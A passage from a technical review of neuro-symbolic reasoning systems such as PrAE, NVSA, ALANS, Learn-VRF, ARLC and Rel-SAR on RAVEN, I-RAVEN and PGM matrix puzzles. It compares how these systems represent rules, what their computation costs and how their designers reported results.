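Distribute three needs no addition, so for this rule NVSA gives each value an unrelated random vector. It then binds the three panels of each row together. The order of binding doesn't matter, so rows with the same three values in different orders give the same result. If the results match for the first two rows and for the first two columns, the rule probably holds. Unbinding the two known panels of the third row from the first row's result then gives the missing value.

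NVSA saves the most computation on the distribute three rule for position in the 3×3 grid. Objects can occupy the nine places in 511 ways, and the rule can use any three of these values in any of 12 arrangements, which makes about 265 million versions. The number of steps needed to check them one by one grows with the cube of the number of values, whereas NVSA only has to compare its result with 511 vectors.

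NVSA scores RAVEN's arithmetic and progression rules on position directly on the probabilities instead of using the vectors. These rules apply to patterns of filled and empty places rather than to quantities.

### What the search costs

Hersche and colleagues compared the reasoning modules on 2,000 RAVEN puzzles per configuration, giving each module the true attribute values. They included a version of PrAE from which they had removed the shortcuts that limit its search, and ran everything on ordinary processors:

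| Reasoning module | 2×2 grid: accuracy | 2×2 grid: minutes | 3×3 grid: accuracy | 3×3 grid: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE, restricted search | 94.67% | 1.0 | 94.21% | 648 |
| PrAE, unrestricted search | 98.82% | 1.1 | 97.50% | 15,408 |
| NVSA | 99.19% | 12.6 | 96.89% | 63.2 |

On the 3×3 grid, unrestricted PrAE took more than ten days in total, or nearly eight minutes per puzzle. Restricting the search cut this to about 19 seconds per puzzle and lowered accuracy by about three points. NVSA took about two seconds per puzzle and kept most of that accuracy. It also used less than 10 GB of memory, where unrestricted PrAE needed more than 53 GB. On the 2×2 grid, however, NVSA was about eleven times slower than unrestricted PrAE, because there are few cases to list and the long vectors add a fixed amount of computation. The vectors help only when an attribute has many possible values.

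Even so, the symbolic part takes up most of NVSA's running time. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) puts its share at 92.1% for NVSA and 80.5% for PrAE. In *CogSys*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured 87% for NVSA, although the symbolic part does only 19% of the arithmetic. Graphics processors are much better suited to the large matrix multiplications of neural networks than to binding. Wan and colleagues also found that total running time rose about fivefold as the puzzles grew from 2×2 to 3×3.

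They report that NVSA takes more than three minutes per task on a desktop graphics processor. This is hard to reconcile with two seconds per puzzle for the reasoning alone, though a "task" may cover many puzzles. A chip they designed cut the time to 0.3 seconds.

### What the design guarantees

Suppose colour never follows progression in the training puzzles. At test time, PrAE and NVSA score progression on colour with the same formula they use for progression on size. The formula has no trainable weights, so training cannot have fitted it to the attribute–rule pairs in those puzzles. If the perception module reads the attribute values correctly and the rule is on the list, an unseen pair is no harder than a seen one. PrAE and NVSA have this property by design, whereas SCL's shared network might learn it.

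The "no harder" guarantee still allows mistakes, and both modules made some on the 3×3 grid even with the true values. More importantly, the condition about perception may fail just when a pair is missing from training, because the perception module learns what the values look like partly through the rules, and some rules teach it more than others. As with SCL, rows of constant colour need not teach the system the order of the shades.

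Hersche and colleagues saw signs of this when they withheld one pair at a time from training. NVSA's accuracy stayed at or near 100% on most pairs but dropped on four of the five that involved progression or arithmetic. They suggest that NVSA may need these rules in training to learn all the attribute values properly. If so, a missing pair lowers accuracy only by impairing perception.

### The closed list

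Neither system can find a rule that is not on its list. Suppose the rows of a puzzle hold 1, 2, 2 objects, then 2, 2, 4, then 1, 3 and a gap. A person may notice that the third number is the product of the first two and answer three. RAVEN's rules don't include multiplication, and none of them fits. But the readings are never quite certain, so some rule will get a tiny score from a possible misreading, and scaling may make that score look like near certainty. The sum rule would most likely win here, because 2 + 2 = 4 fits the second row and the first row needs only one misreading. The system would then answer four.

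Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PrAE needs "strong prior knowledge" of the possible rules, and that an ideal method would work them out for itself. They took their list of rules from a 1990 psychological study of Raven's test. Much older programs have the same limit. According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, all the approaches before the learning-based ones relied on predefined objects and rules.

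The limit does not show on RAVEN and I-RAVEN, because the designer's list of rules is the same as the puzzle generator's, but it appears when a system moves to another dataset. PrAE works only on RAVEN-style puzzles, and Hersche and colleagues had to redesign much of NVSA before it could handle PGM. They wrote formulas for consistent union and for the logical rules XOR, OR and AND, and had NVSA check columns as well as rows. The logical rules also required describing a panel as a set of values, such as "squares and triangles", which they capped at four values to limit computation. They also added a small trained network to estimate which attributes follow a rule, since only some do in PGM.

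The algebraic system of Xu, Vaidya and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Visual Reasoning*, relies somewhat less on a fixed list of rules. Its perception module consists of object detectors trained separately on images with attribute labels, and it outputs definite values, not probabilities. The reasoning module needs no training. It represents an object as a product of variables, such as x(square) · x(black) · x(large), and a panel as an ideal, which is the set of all polynomials built by multiplying each of the panel's objects by any polynomial and adding the results. Such an ideal splits into simpler parts, much as a whole number splits into prime factors. If the ideals of all three panels in a row share the part that stands for "black", colour is constant along the row.

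Four hand-designed modules look for patterns of this sort:

- The first checks whether the values of an attribute stay the same from panel to panel.
- The second checks whether the same set of values returns in each row.
- The third shifts values by a fixed step and checks whether the panels then agree, which detects progression.
- The fourth tries addition and subtraction on numbers.

The system puts each candidate in the gap, counts the patterns that all three rows share, and picks the candidate with the highest count. It reached 93.2% on I-RAVEN.

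Because the modules search for general kinds of regularity, the system sometimes finds patterns that the puzzle generator did not put there. In one puzzle, the intended rule was that the third number is the sum of the first two. The system also found that every panel held either one or two objects, and it gave two candidates the same top score. Xu and colleagues reasonably call the new pattern "arguably very natural to humans", but it made the puzzle harder to answer, because more candidates fit at least one pattern when the system finds more of them.

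The system is still limited to the operations it is given, however. It could solve the multiplication puzzle if its designers added multiplication to the fourth module, which they say is possible, but it would not come up with multiplication by itself. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written functions with trainable ones. NVSA's designers reached a similar view of their own system. In *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024) write that NVSA "requires complete knowledge of the problem", and they set out to learn the rule formulas from examples instead.

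## How systems that learn the rules work

PrAE and NVSA choose among hand-written rules. Four later systems, ALANS, Learn-VRF, ARLC and Rel-SAR, infer at least part of the rules. Zhang, who helped to build both PrAE and ALANS, writes in his dissertation that PrAE turns induction into abduction because it starts with explicit knowledge of the rules, while ALANS carries out the induction itself. Each of the four still looks for rules of a general form that its designers chose. They differ in how much that form allows and in whether they infer the rules during training or separately for each puzzle.

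### ALANS: solving an equation for each puzzle

ALANS, the ALgebra-Aware Neuro-Semi-Symbolic learner, reads panels as PrAE does but reasons about the values differently. It represents each value as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, following a scheme that Zhang and colleagues took from Peano's axioms. These axioms build the whole numbers from a zero and a "successor" operation that leads from each number to the next. ALANS learns a matrix M₀ for zero and a matrix M for the step to the next value, with a separate pair for each attribute. The value k is then

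M(k) = Mᵏ M₀

so the matrix for 5 is always one step beyond the matrix for 4. When Zhang and colleagues gave each value an unrelated matrix instead, accuracy dropped sharply.

A rule is a matrix too, called the operator T. If a rule combines the first two panels of a row, x and y, into the third, z, then T should satisfy M(x) T M(y) = M(z) in every row. ALANS doesn't know T in advance. It looks for the T that minimises

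Σ ‖M(x) T M(y) − M(z)‖² + λ‖T‖²

summed over the first two rows, where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The term with λ penalises large entries and keeps the solution stable. This is regularised linear regression, and a formula gives the answer directly, without trial and error.

The method is easier to follow with single numbers in place of matrices. Let M = 2 and M₀ = 1, so that 2ᵏ represents k. In the example puzzle, the rows hold 1, 2, 3 objects, then 1, 3, 4, then 1, 2 and a gap. The first two rows become 2, 4, 8 and 2, 8, 16, and the regression minimises

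(2 × T × 4 − 8)² + (2 × T × 8 − 16)² + λT²

The solution is T = 320 / (320 + λ), which is 1 if λ is negligible. The operator for addition is 1 because multiplying powers of two already adds their exponents. Applying it to the third row gives 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 = 2³, or three objects.

ALANS also tries rules that link one panel to the next. For these, it drops one of the two values from the equation, so that T × M(x) = M(y). In the toy version, T is 2 for progression by one, ½ for progression downwards by one, and 1 for a constant row. Progression by three would give T = 8. No RAVEN puzzle uses that step and PrAE's list doesn't include it, but a system of this kind can find it because it doesn't need a list of steps. Another type of operator, for distribute three, works on whole rows of three values.

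ALANS chooses between the types by giving each a probability proportional to e^(−error), where the error is what remains after fitting. In the example, the addition operator leaves no error and the best progression operator, T ≈ 2.09, leaves an error of about 15, so nearly all the probability goes to addition.

The form of the equation still limits which rules ALANS can find. Subtraction doesn't fit the toy version, because T would have to be ¼ when the second panel holds one object and 1/16 when it holds two. It fits only if the equation is rearranged so that the second and third values combine to give the first. Multiplication doesn't fit either arrangement. In the puzzle with rows 1, 2, 2, then 2, 2, 4, then 1, 3 and a gap, the best compromise is T = 0.9. This predicts 2 × 0.9 × 8 = 14.4, which is closest to 16 = 2⁴, so the toy system answers four instead of three. A system with a closed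 list of rules would most likely make the same mistake. Full matrices have more entries to adjust than a single number, but they must satisfy the same equation.

When perception is uncertain, ALANS minimises the average error over all possible readings, which can make even the correct type of rule fit badly. In the PrAE example, the first panel of the second row holds 1, the second holds 3 (with probability 0.9) or 2, and the third holds 4 (with probability 0.8) or 3. The most probable reading of each panel is still correct, but the regression now gives T ≈ 0.94, and the remaining error rises from 0 to about 15.6. The wrong type of rule left that much error when every reading was certain. In the third row, the first panel holds 1 (with probability 0.9) or 2 and the second holds 2 (with probability 0.7) or 1, so the encoded values average 2.2 and 3.4 instead of 2 and 4. The prediction is 2.2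 × 0.94 × 3.4 ≈ 7.0, which is still closest to 8. The toy system therefore still answers three, though it might not with more uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perception has to be "not only correct but also certain".

ALANS then turns the predicted matrix back into probabilities for each value and, like PrAE, picks the candidate panel closest to them. Training adjusts the perception networks and the matrices M and M₀. Backpropagation can pass through the regression because it has a closed-form solution. ALANS solves for the operators again in each puzzle instead of storing them.

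Training still needs rule labels, which give the correct operator type for each attribute, and the same three stages as PrAE. On their code page, Zhang and colleagues warn that training from scratch is "extremely hard" and supply partly trained networks to start from. The code can train only on configurations with a single part, such as a 2×2 grid.

### Learn-VRF: filling the slots of a formula

Learn-VRF ("learn VSA rule formulations", where VSA means vector-symbolic architecture) comes from the group that built NVSA and uses the same kind of vectors. Di Stefano (2023) developed the idea in *Exploring Abstract Reasoning Methods Working with Disentangled Visual Attributes*, starting with a single network for all attributes, then training one for each attribute, and then one for each rule on each attribute. He next replaced the networks with a "Learnable Formula", and finally let all the attributes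 share one set of formulas.

That last step allows a rule learned on size to work on colour. An ordinary network that takes in a list of probabilities can't easily be shared between attributes, because the lists have different lengths (there are five types but ten colours). In Learn-VRF, every attribute is represented as a vector of 1,024 entries, so the same formula can process any of them.

The formula has six slots. Binding adds the encoded numbers and unbinding subtracts them, so it amounts to

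missing value = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) − (c₄ + c₅ + c₆)

Each slot can hold the value of any context panel or zero, and the system has to learn which. During training, a slot contains a weighted average of the eight panels and zero, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. One weight in each slot should gradually come to dominate, and reading off the largest weights then gives an explicit formula.

Hersche and colleagues published the formulas that Learn-VRF learned for puzzles with one centred object. If p₁ to p₈ are the context panels in reading order, they are:

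| Learned formula | Simplified | Rules given by the designers |
|---|---|---|
| (p₈ + p₇ + p₇) − (0 + p₇ + 0) | p₇ + p₈ | Arithmetic, sum |
| (p₈ + p₈ + p₇) − (p₈ + p₈ + p₈) | p₇ − p₈ | Arithmetic, difference |
| (p₃ + p₇ + p₈) − (0 + p₈ + p₁) | p₇ + p₃ − p₁ | Progression |
| (p₈ + p₁ + p₇) − (0 + p₂ + p₈) | p₇ + p₁ − p₂ | Distribute three (shifting right), constant |
| (p₈ + p₂ + p₆) − (p₆ + 0 + p₁) | p₈ + p₂ − p₁ | Distribute three (shifting left), constant |

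These formulas are correct, but a person would state the rules differently. The formula for progression adds the total change across the first row to the first value of the third. The last formula also works for progression, because p₂ − p₁ is the step size and adding it to p₈ gives the right answer. Many different fillings are equivalent, because any panel that appears on both sides of the minus sign cancels out. A reader can inspect the weights, but has to do the algebra to see what rule they express.

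Learn-VRF learns three formulas per rule, one to predict the last panel of each row. To decide which rule applies to a puzzle, it compares each rule's predictions for the first two rows with the actual panels, and uses the similarity as its confidence in that rule. The more accurate version predicts the missing panel by averaging all the rules' predictions for it, weighted by confidence.

Learn-VRF's training loss measures how far the predicted last panels of the three rows are from the true ones. It uses no rule labels or wrong candidates, so the system has to learn its formulas from the correct panels alone. The designer therefore supplies less than in ALANS. But Hersche and colleagues gave Learn-VRF the true attribute values, so it never had to learn to read a panel, which is what made ALANS difficult to train. They also set the number of rules to match the dataset, which probably matters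 less because spare rules can duplicate others.

The formula can express only sums and differences of whole panel values, so it cannot express RAVEN's progression and arithmetic rules on position, where the third panel may, for example, have an object in every place that is filled in either of the first two. These rules appear in between 23.9% and 26.7% of the I-RAVEN test puzzles with a grid, depending on the configuration. NVSA avoided the problem by handling these rules separately, outside its vectors.

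### ARLC: the same formula for every row

Learn-VRF has a separate formula for each row, so the three formulas of a rule need not agree. The system might select a rule because its first two formulas fit, then apply a third that expresses something else. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024) removed this possibility in the successor system, ARLC (Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness), described in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*.

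ARLC defines its slots relative to the row it is predicting, instead of by fixed places in the grid. The slots x₁ and x₂ are the first two panels of that row, and o₁ to o₅ are five context panels from the other rows. "x₁ + x₂" therefore means the sum rule in any row, so the system can use one formula to test the rule on the first two rows and complete the third. The other rows contain six panels, but the context has only five because one of the six is the missing panel when the system predicts row one or two.

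ARLC also has twelve slots, six added and six subtracted. The extra slots make it easier to tell rules apart. Suppose the rows hold 4, 1, 5 objects, then 2, 3, 5, then 1, 2 and a gap. The rule is a sum and the answer is three. Distribute three, however, has the short formula

(o₁ + o₂ + o₃) − x₁ − x₂

which takes the total of another complete row and subtracts the two known panels. In the first row this gives 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and in the second 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. Both are right, so the two rules tie, even though distribute three would predict seven for the missing panel.

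With more slots, the formula can include a check. When distribute three holds, each column contains the same three values as each row, so a row and a column have the same total. Adding the term

(o₁ + o₂ + o₃) − (o₁ + o₄ + x₁)

changes nothing in that case, because the row total and the column total cancel. In this puzzle, the row total is 10 and the first column adds up to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The longer formula therefore predicts 8 where the panel shows 5, in both rows, and the sum rule wins. Camposampiero and colleagues illustrate the point with a different puzzle, but in theirs the row and the column both happen to add up to 18, so the check comes to zero and the tie remains. The idea works, though not for every puzzle.

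ARLC also processes number and position separately. Learn-VRF combined these two attributes into one vector using trainable "key" vectors, which made up 81% of its parameters, and the combined vectors no longer supported arithmetic. Without the keys, ARLC has 480 trainable weights, which is five rules times twelve slots times eight possible fillings (two panels from the row, five from the context, and zero).

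A designer who knows a rule can also set the weights by hand, putting a weight of one on the correct panel in each slot and zero elsewhere. Camposampiero and colleagues built three versions of ARLC: one with all the rules programmed in, one that trains further after programming, and one that learns from scratch. The programmed version needs only four rules, because the constant rule is progression with a step of zero. Further training did not erase the programmed rules. That makes ARLC a useful compromise for problems where the designer knows only some of the rules, although the programmed version started with all of them.

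ARLC still cannot learn the position rules that Learn-VRF missed. Camposampiero and colleagues say this is because its formulas work on whole panels, while those rules depend on whether each individual place is filled.

### Rel-SAR: different vectors for different kinds of value

Rel-SAR tackles the position rules by changing the vectors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, give the system three kinds of vector whose arithmetic differs:

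- Numeric vectors represent ordinary quantities such as size or number. Binding two of them adds the quantities, as in NVSA.
- Circular vectors represent positions, and the addition wraps round. In a 2×2 grid, one step on from place 4 is place 1.
- Boolean vectors have a cycle of only two, for false (0) and true (1). Binding a value to "true" therefore reverses it.

Circular vectors make progression on position easy. Rel-SAR binds the vector for each place in a grid to a vector for "filled" or "empty", then adds the results to represent the whole grid. Binding this sum to the vector for one step moves every object forward one place. If places 1 and 4 of a 2×2 grid are filled, the result has places 2 and 1 filled, because the last place wraps around to the first.

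One function covers all the numerical rules. It raises the vector of each panel in a row to some power and binds the results together, which in ordinary numbers means

op₁ × v₁ + op₂ × v₂ + op₃ × v₃ = r

Here v₁ to v₃ are the values in the row, and the three multipliers and r together define the rule. A rule holds if the same multipliers give the same r in every row. Two rows from the table in which Sun and colleagues list the rules show how it works:

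| Rule | op₁ | op₂ | op₃ | r | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression upwards | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 or 2 | v₃ − v₂ = 1 or 2 |
| Arithmetic, sum | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | v₃ − v₁ − v₂ = 0 |

In the example puzzle, the sum rule gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 in the first row and 4 − 1 − 3 = 0 in the second. Rel-SAR applies the rule by solving the same equation for the last value, which gives v₃ = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

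Arithmetic on position needs a separate logical function, which Rel-SAR applies to each place in the grid. The function's multipliers determine which of the three values it reverses before it joins the first two with AND. For the rule "filled in either panel", it reverses all three, because the rule is equivalent to saying that a place is empty in the third panel exactly when it is empty in both of the others. Sun and colleagues also give a longer function that can express XOR, which RAVEN doesn't use.

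Rel-SAR learns how to find the multipliers. It uses two five-layer networks, one for the numerical function and one for the logical function. Each takes in an attribute's values in the context panels and outputs the multipliers directly. The system then computes r for each row and measures how well the results agree. It tries the numerical function on pairs of neighbouring panels and on whole rows, and keeps the version whose results agree better.

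The agreement score can't always distinguish between rules. Distribute three has multipliers of +1, +1, +1 and allows any r, so it requires only that each row has the same total. The rows 4, 1, 5 and 2, 3, 5 both total ten, but they also fit the sum rule. In such cases, the network's first output has to be right. Sun and colleagues suspect that this network, which has no built-in reason to treat unfamiliar values like familiar ones, causes Rel-SAR's weaker results on some unseen attribute–rule pairs. ALANS has an advantage with unfamiliar values because its regression contains no trained weights, although the matrices it works on were learned.

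How much Rel-SAR learns about the rules depends on how it is trained. When it trains on pictures without attribute labels, Sun and colleagues use the rule labels to look up the right multipliers in their table, and the network learns to reproduce them. In effect, the designers have written out the rules, and the system learns to recognise which one applies. When it trains with attribute labels, which give the true values in each panel, the loss is lower when the multipliers make the rows agree, and the network has to find these multipliers without seeing the table.

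### What the designers still supply

| System | Learned in training | Worked out for each puzzle | Supplied by the designers | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALANS | Perception; matrices for zero and for one step | The operator T | The equation; types of operator by number of panels | Rule labels |
| Learn-VRF | Which panels fill six slots, separately for each row | How well each learned rule fits | The formula; the number of rules | True attribute values |
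| ARLC | Which panels fill twelve slots, once for all rows | How well each learned rule fits | The formula; the number of rules; the rules themselves in the programmed versions | True attribute values |
| Rel-SAR | Perception; networks that output the multipliers | The multipliers and r | Both functions; the kind of vector for each attribute; whether a rule links two or three panels | Rule labels or attribute labels |

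All four systems also receive the list of attributes, so none has to discover that size matters and rotation doesn't. Each treats the attributes as independent, apart from the link between number and position, and so would be unable to learn a rule such as "the larger the object, the darker it is". Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation of ALANS, along with the assumption that the possible values of each attribute are known in advance.

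The number of panels that a rule links, its arity, restricts Learn-VRF and ARLC less than the other two systems. These two don't need it specified in advance, because a slot can hold zero and a rule can leave out any number of panels, but their designers do have to choose the number of slots. No choice of slots, multipliers or operators in these systems can express multiplication, so all four would fail on a rule based on products.

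Learn-VRF and ARLC fix their formulas during training. If size followed the sum rule in training but colour never did, they can apply the same formula to colour. If no attribute followed the sum rule, training gives them no reason to form that formula, and they can't form it later while solving a puzzle. ALANS can, at least in principle, because it solves for the operator in each puzzle. A test with a new rule is therefore fairer for ALANS than for PrAE, which already has the rule, but the designers of ALANS still built in the kind of rule to look for by including operators that combine two panels.

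## Results reported by the systems' own designers

Most published scores for these systems come from the people who built them. The builders also chose the test puzzles, the rival systems and the training labels, and those choices can matter as much as the design of the system. On in-distribution tests, the best purely learned system and the best neuro-symbolic system are almost level:

| System | Design | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
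|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | Purely learned | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| DCNet | Purely learned | 93.6% | 49.4% |
| SCL | Purely learned | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| DRNet | Purely learned | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| ALANS | Neuro-symbolic | 74.4% | 78.5% |
| NVSA | Neuro-symbolic | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| Rel-SAR | Neuro-symbolic | 96.5% | 98.0% |

Wu and colleagues reported the figures for SCL, Zhang and colleagues for ALANS, Hersche and colleagues for NVSA, Zhao and colleagues for DRNet, and Sun and colleagues for Rel-SAR. Other researchers measured CoPINet and DCNet on I-RAVEN.

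DRNet and Rel-SAR differ by less than half a point on each dataset, so explicit rules bring no visible advantage on familiar kinds of puzzle. CoPINet and DCNet both scored higher on RAVEN than the college students, who averaged 84.4%, but lost about half their accuracy on I-RAVEN. RAVEN and I-RAVEN have the same context panels and rules and differ only in their candidate panels.

### How RAVEN's candidates reveal the answer

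RAVEN's generator makes each wrong candidate by copying the correct panel and changing one randomly chosen attribute. If the correct panel shows three large grey circles, the eight candidates might be these:

| Candidate | Number | Type | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three | Circle | Large | Grey |
| 2 | Four | Circle | Large | Grey |
| 3 | Two | Circle | Large | Grey |
| 4 | Three | Square | Large | Grey |
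| 5 | Three | Triangle | Large | Grey |
| 6 | Three | Circle | Small | Grey |
| 7 | Three | Circle | Large | Black |
| 8 | Three | Circle | Large | White |

The most common values among the candidates are three for number, circle for type, large for size and grey for colour. Only candidate 1 has all four, and it is the right answer. A solver can find it by counting, without looking at the context panels.

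Hu and colleagues removed this clue in I-RAVEN by building the eight candidates in three rounds. They start with the correct panel and add a copy with one attribute changed. They then copy both panels with a second attribute changed, and copy all four with a third changed. Each of the three attributes has its correct value in four candidates and a wrong value in the other four, so counting how often each value appears does not help identify the answer.

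When Wu and colleagues blanked out RAVEN's context panels, CoPINet did better than it had with them, while SCL fell to chance. SCL scores each completed matrix separately, so it cannot count values across the candidates.

PrAE, ALANS and NVSA are also immune to the bias in RAVEN's answer choices, because they predict the missing panel first and then score each candidate against that prediction, without comparing it with the other seven. Hersche and colleagues trained NVSA only on RAVEN and tested it on both RAVEN and I-RAVEN, and its accuracy hardly changed. Explicit rules aren't necessary for this immunity, since SCL has it without them.

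Systems that predict the answer before comparing it with the candidates tend to score slightly higher on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. ALANS gained 4.1 points and Rel-SAR gained 1.5. PrAE, which Hersche and colleagues retrained for their comparison, rose from 60.3% to 71.1%. This is probably because I-RAVEN's wrong candidates often differ from the correct one in two or three attributes. Suppose a system predicts three large circles but can't work out the colour. In the RAVEN example, it has to choose between candidates 1, 7 and 8. In I-RAVEN, usually at most one wrong candidate differs only in colour, so the system has at least an even chance of choosing correctly. I-RAVEN is therefore easier for systems that predict imperfectly, although it is harder for networks that relied on the candidates.

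### One network, three scores

Hersche and colleagues described NVSA's 88.1% on I-RAVEN as a new record, although Wu and colleagues had already reported 95.0% for SCL. They based the claim on their own retraining of SCL, which gave 84.3%. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on ALANS, put SCL at 80.5%. The gap between the first two figures comes almost entirely from the grids:

| Configuration (I-RAVEN) | SCL, Wu and colleagues | SCL, Hersche and colleagues | NVSA |
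|---|---|---|---|
| One centred object | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 2×2 grid | 96.2% | 68.9% | 96.2% |
| 3×3 grid | 89.5% | 43.0% | 54.3% |
| Side by side | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| One above the other | 97.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| One inside another | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Small grid inside a larger object | 87.7% | 82.6% | 67.1% |
| Average | 95.0% | 84.3% | 88.1% |

Wu and colleagues trained one SCL network on 42,000 puzzles from all seven configurations. Hersche and colleagues trained a separate SCL network on 6,000 puzzles for each configuration, and trained NVSA the same way. The extra puzzles probably helped SCL most on the grids, where a panel can hold many objects. Wu and colleagues trained five times and reported the test result of the run that did best on the validation puzzles, while Hersche and colleagues reported the average of five runs.

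When both systems are trained on one configuration at a time, and so on the same puzzles, NVSA leads SCL by 3.8 points. It is far better on the 2×2 grid and somewhat better on the 3×3 grid, though SCL is well ahead on the small grid inside a larger object. For comparing how well each design can do, the relevant figure for SCL is 95.0%, which puts NVSA about seven points behind. A proper ranking needs one team to train all the systems in the same way, as Małkiński and Mańdziuk later did.

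NVSA also had more help than SCL. Its designers built all the rules into it, trained it on rule labels and told its reasoning module which configuration each puzzle used. Its image network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wu and colleagues trained SCL on the correct answers alone.

With attribute labels, which give the true type, size, colour and position of every object, NVSA's average on I-RAVEN rose from 88.1% to 99.0%, and its score on the 3×3 grid rose from 54.3% to 97.1%. The rules were the same in both versions, so the whole gain came from better perception. The gain in the average was almost three times NVSA's lead over the retrained SCL. None of the purely learned systems in the comparison received attribute labels.

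Some errors on the small grid inside a larger object are due to the dataset. Hersche and colleagues found that the drawing program sometimes drew inner squares of neighbouring sizes identically because its resolution was too low, so no perception module could tell those sizes apart. This affected 42% of the panels in that configuration.

### NVSA on PGM

NVSA was the first neuro-symbolic system tested on PGM. It scored 68.3% on the "neutral" version, which is PGM's in-distribution test and so does not measure generalisation to new kinds of puzzle. Hersche and colleagues called NVSA highly competitive with MRNet, a purely learned network that compares panels at several image scales. MRNet also scored 68.3% when they trained it from scratch, but its designers had published a score of 93.4%. SCL's published score was 88.9%, and Hersche and colleagues could not retrain it because its public code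 worked only for RAVEN.

It is hard to tell how much of MRNet's 25-point gap comes from the retraining and how much from the original report. Either way, the evidence doesn't show that explicit rules help on PGM. Perception seems to have been the main obstacle. A single shape in PGM has 6,300 possible combinations of values, and NVSA's original image network usually learned to recognise only one attribute. Hersche and colleagues replaced it with four networks that each handled two attributes, and trained them on puzzles with one rule. Even so, accuracy varied by about five points between runs.

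### Four ways of testing on new puzzles

The designers' out-of-distribution tests differ in what they withhold, which configurations they use and how much the system already knows:

| System | Withheld from training | Configuration tested | Help for the system | Purely learned rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | Every configuration except the 2×2 grid | All seven | All the rules; rule labels | Nine networks, without SCL |
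| ALANS | Some of the rules | 3×3 grid | The form of the rules; rule labels | Eight networks, with SCL |
| NVSA | One attribute–rule pair at a time | Side by side | All the rules; rule labels | LEN and CoPINet |
| Learn-VRF | One attribute–rule pair at a time | One centred object | The form of the rules; true attribute values | A separate network for each attribute |

### Training on a single configuration

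Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE and nine purely learned networks only on 2×2 grids, then tested them on all seven configurations. PrAE averaged 65.0% on RAVEN and 77.0% on I-RAVEN. CoPINet, the best learned network on RAVEN, scored 53.0% there and 22.8% on I-RAVEN. SRAN was the best learned network on I-RAVEN, with 29.1%.

These averages include the 2×2 grid itself, which all the systems had seen in training. Separating it from the other six configurations gives a different view of the I-RAVEN results:

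| System | 2×2 grid (seen in training) | Average of the six new configurations | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | 85.4% | 75.6% | 9.7 |
| SRAN | 38.3% | 27.5% | 10.8 |
| CoPINet | 31.1% | 21.5% | 9.6 |

All three systems lost about ten points when the configuration changed, so most of PrAE's lead was already there on the 2×2 puzzles, which the purely learned networks had hardly learned to solve. But relative to the 12.5% expected from guessing, CoPINet lost about half of its gain in accuracy, while PrAE lost about an eighth. The result supports PrAE's design, but mainly as a way of learning from 6,000 puzzles.

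Zhang and colleagues' comparison would have been more useful if it had included a stronger system such as SCL, which came out the year before. SCL reached 68.9% on the 2×2 grid when Hersche and colleagues trained it on that configuration alone. If it had kept most of that accuracy on the other configurations, PrAE's advantage would have looked much smaller.

PrAE scored 96.3% on objects side by side and 97.4% on objects one above the other, both higher than on the grid it had trained on. Its score fell to 63.5% on one object inside another and to 45.6% on the 3×3 grid. The rules work the same way in every configuration, so these differences must come largely from perception. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses on nested objects to the unfamiliar look of overlapping shapes, and those on the 3×3 grid to the uncertainty that builds up over many objects. PrAE also has fewer chances to misread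 a panel with two objects than one with four, which would explain why some new configurations were easier than the familiar one.

### Withholding whole kinds of rule

The tests of ALANS deal more directly with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues sorted the rules by the number of panels each one links. Constant and progression are unary, arithmetic is binary and distribute three is ternary. They then built three tests, named after properties that Fodor and Pylyshyn and their successors expected of a thinking system:

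- Systematicity: training contains some rules of each type, and the test contains the others. A split of this kind could, for example, train a system on addition and test it on subtraction.
- Productivity: training contains only unary rules, and the test contains only binary ones. The idea is that adding three amounts to taking one step three times, so a system that understands steps should be able to manage sums.
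- Localism: training contains only binary rules, and the test contains only unary ones.

Every puzzle used the 3×3 grid, and each test had 6,000 training puzzles. With candidates generated as in I-RAVEN, the results were:

| Test | ALANS | SCL | CoPINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | 64.8% | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| Productivity | 65.6% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| Localism | 65.9% | 30.0% | 31.9% |

ALANS was more than 30 points ahead of every purely learned network in all three tests. When Zhang and colleagues generated the candidates as in RAVEN, CoPINet rose to about 60% on each test, presumably because it could again identify the answer from the candidates alone. ALANS averaged 79.6% on that version, so its lead over CoPINet shrank from 39 points to 20.

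The comparison with SCL is better evidence than the one with PrAE, because SCL can learn the ordinary version of the task. In Zhang and colleagues' in-distribution test, SCL scored 69.9% on the 3×3 grid of I-RAVEN and ALANS 72.9%. When rules were withheld from training, SCL's average fell by 44 points and ALANS's by 7.5.

SCL's accuracy may have fallen partly because it had less training data, since the full dataset has 42,000 training puzzles and each of these tests has 6,000. When Hersche and colleagues trained SCL on 6,000 ordinary 3×3 puzzles, it reached only 43.0%. Compared with that figure, SCL lost about 17 points on the new rules, which is still more than twice the loss for ALANS but much smaller than the drop in the raw scores.

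ALANS also had information about the withheld rules, because its built-in operators include a type that combines two panels. In the productivity test, SCL had only constant rows and steady steps to learn from, and nothing in them indicated that a third panel might depend on both of the others. People who take the test have usually met addition before, so building in some such knowledge isn't unreasonable, but the gap partly reflects what the designers knew about RAVEN's rules.

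Perception errors also lowered ALANS's scores. With the true attribute values, it averaged 87.5% on the three tests. Replacing its linked number matrices with unrelated ones cut the average to 45.2%.

### Withholding attribute–rule pairs

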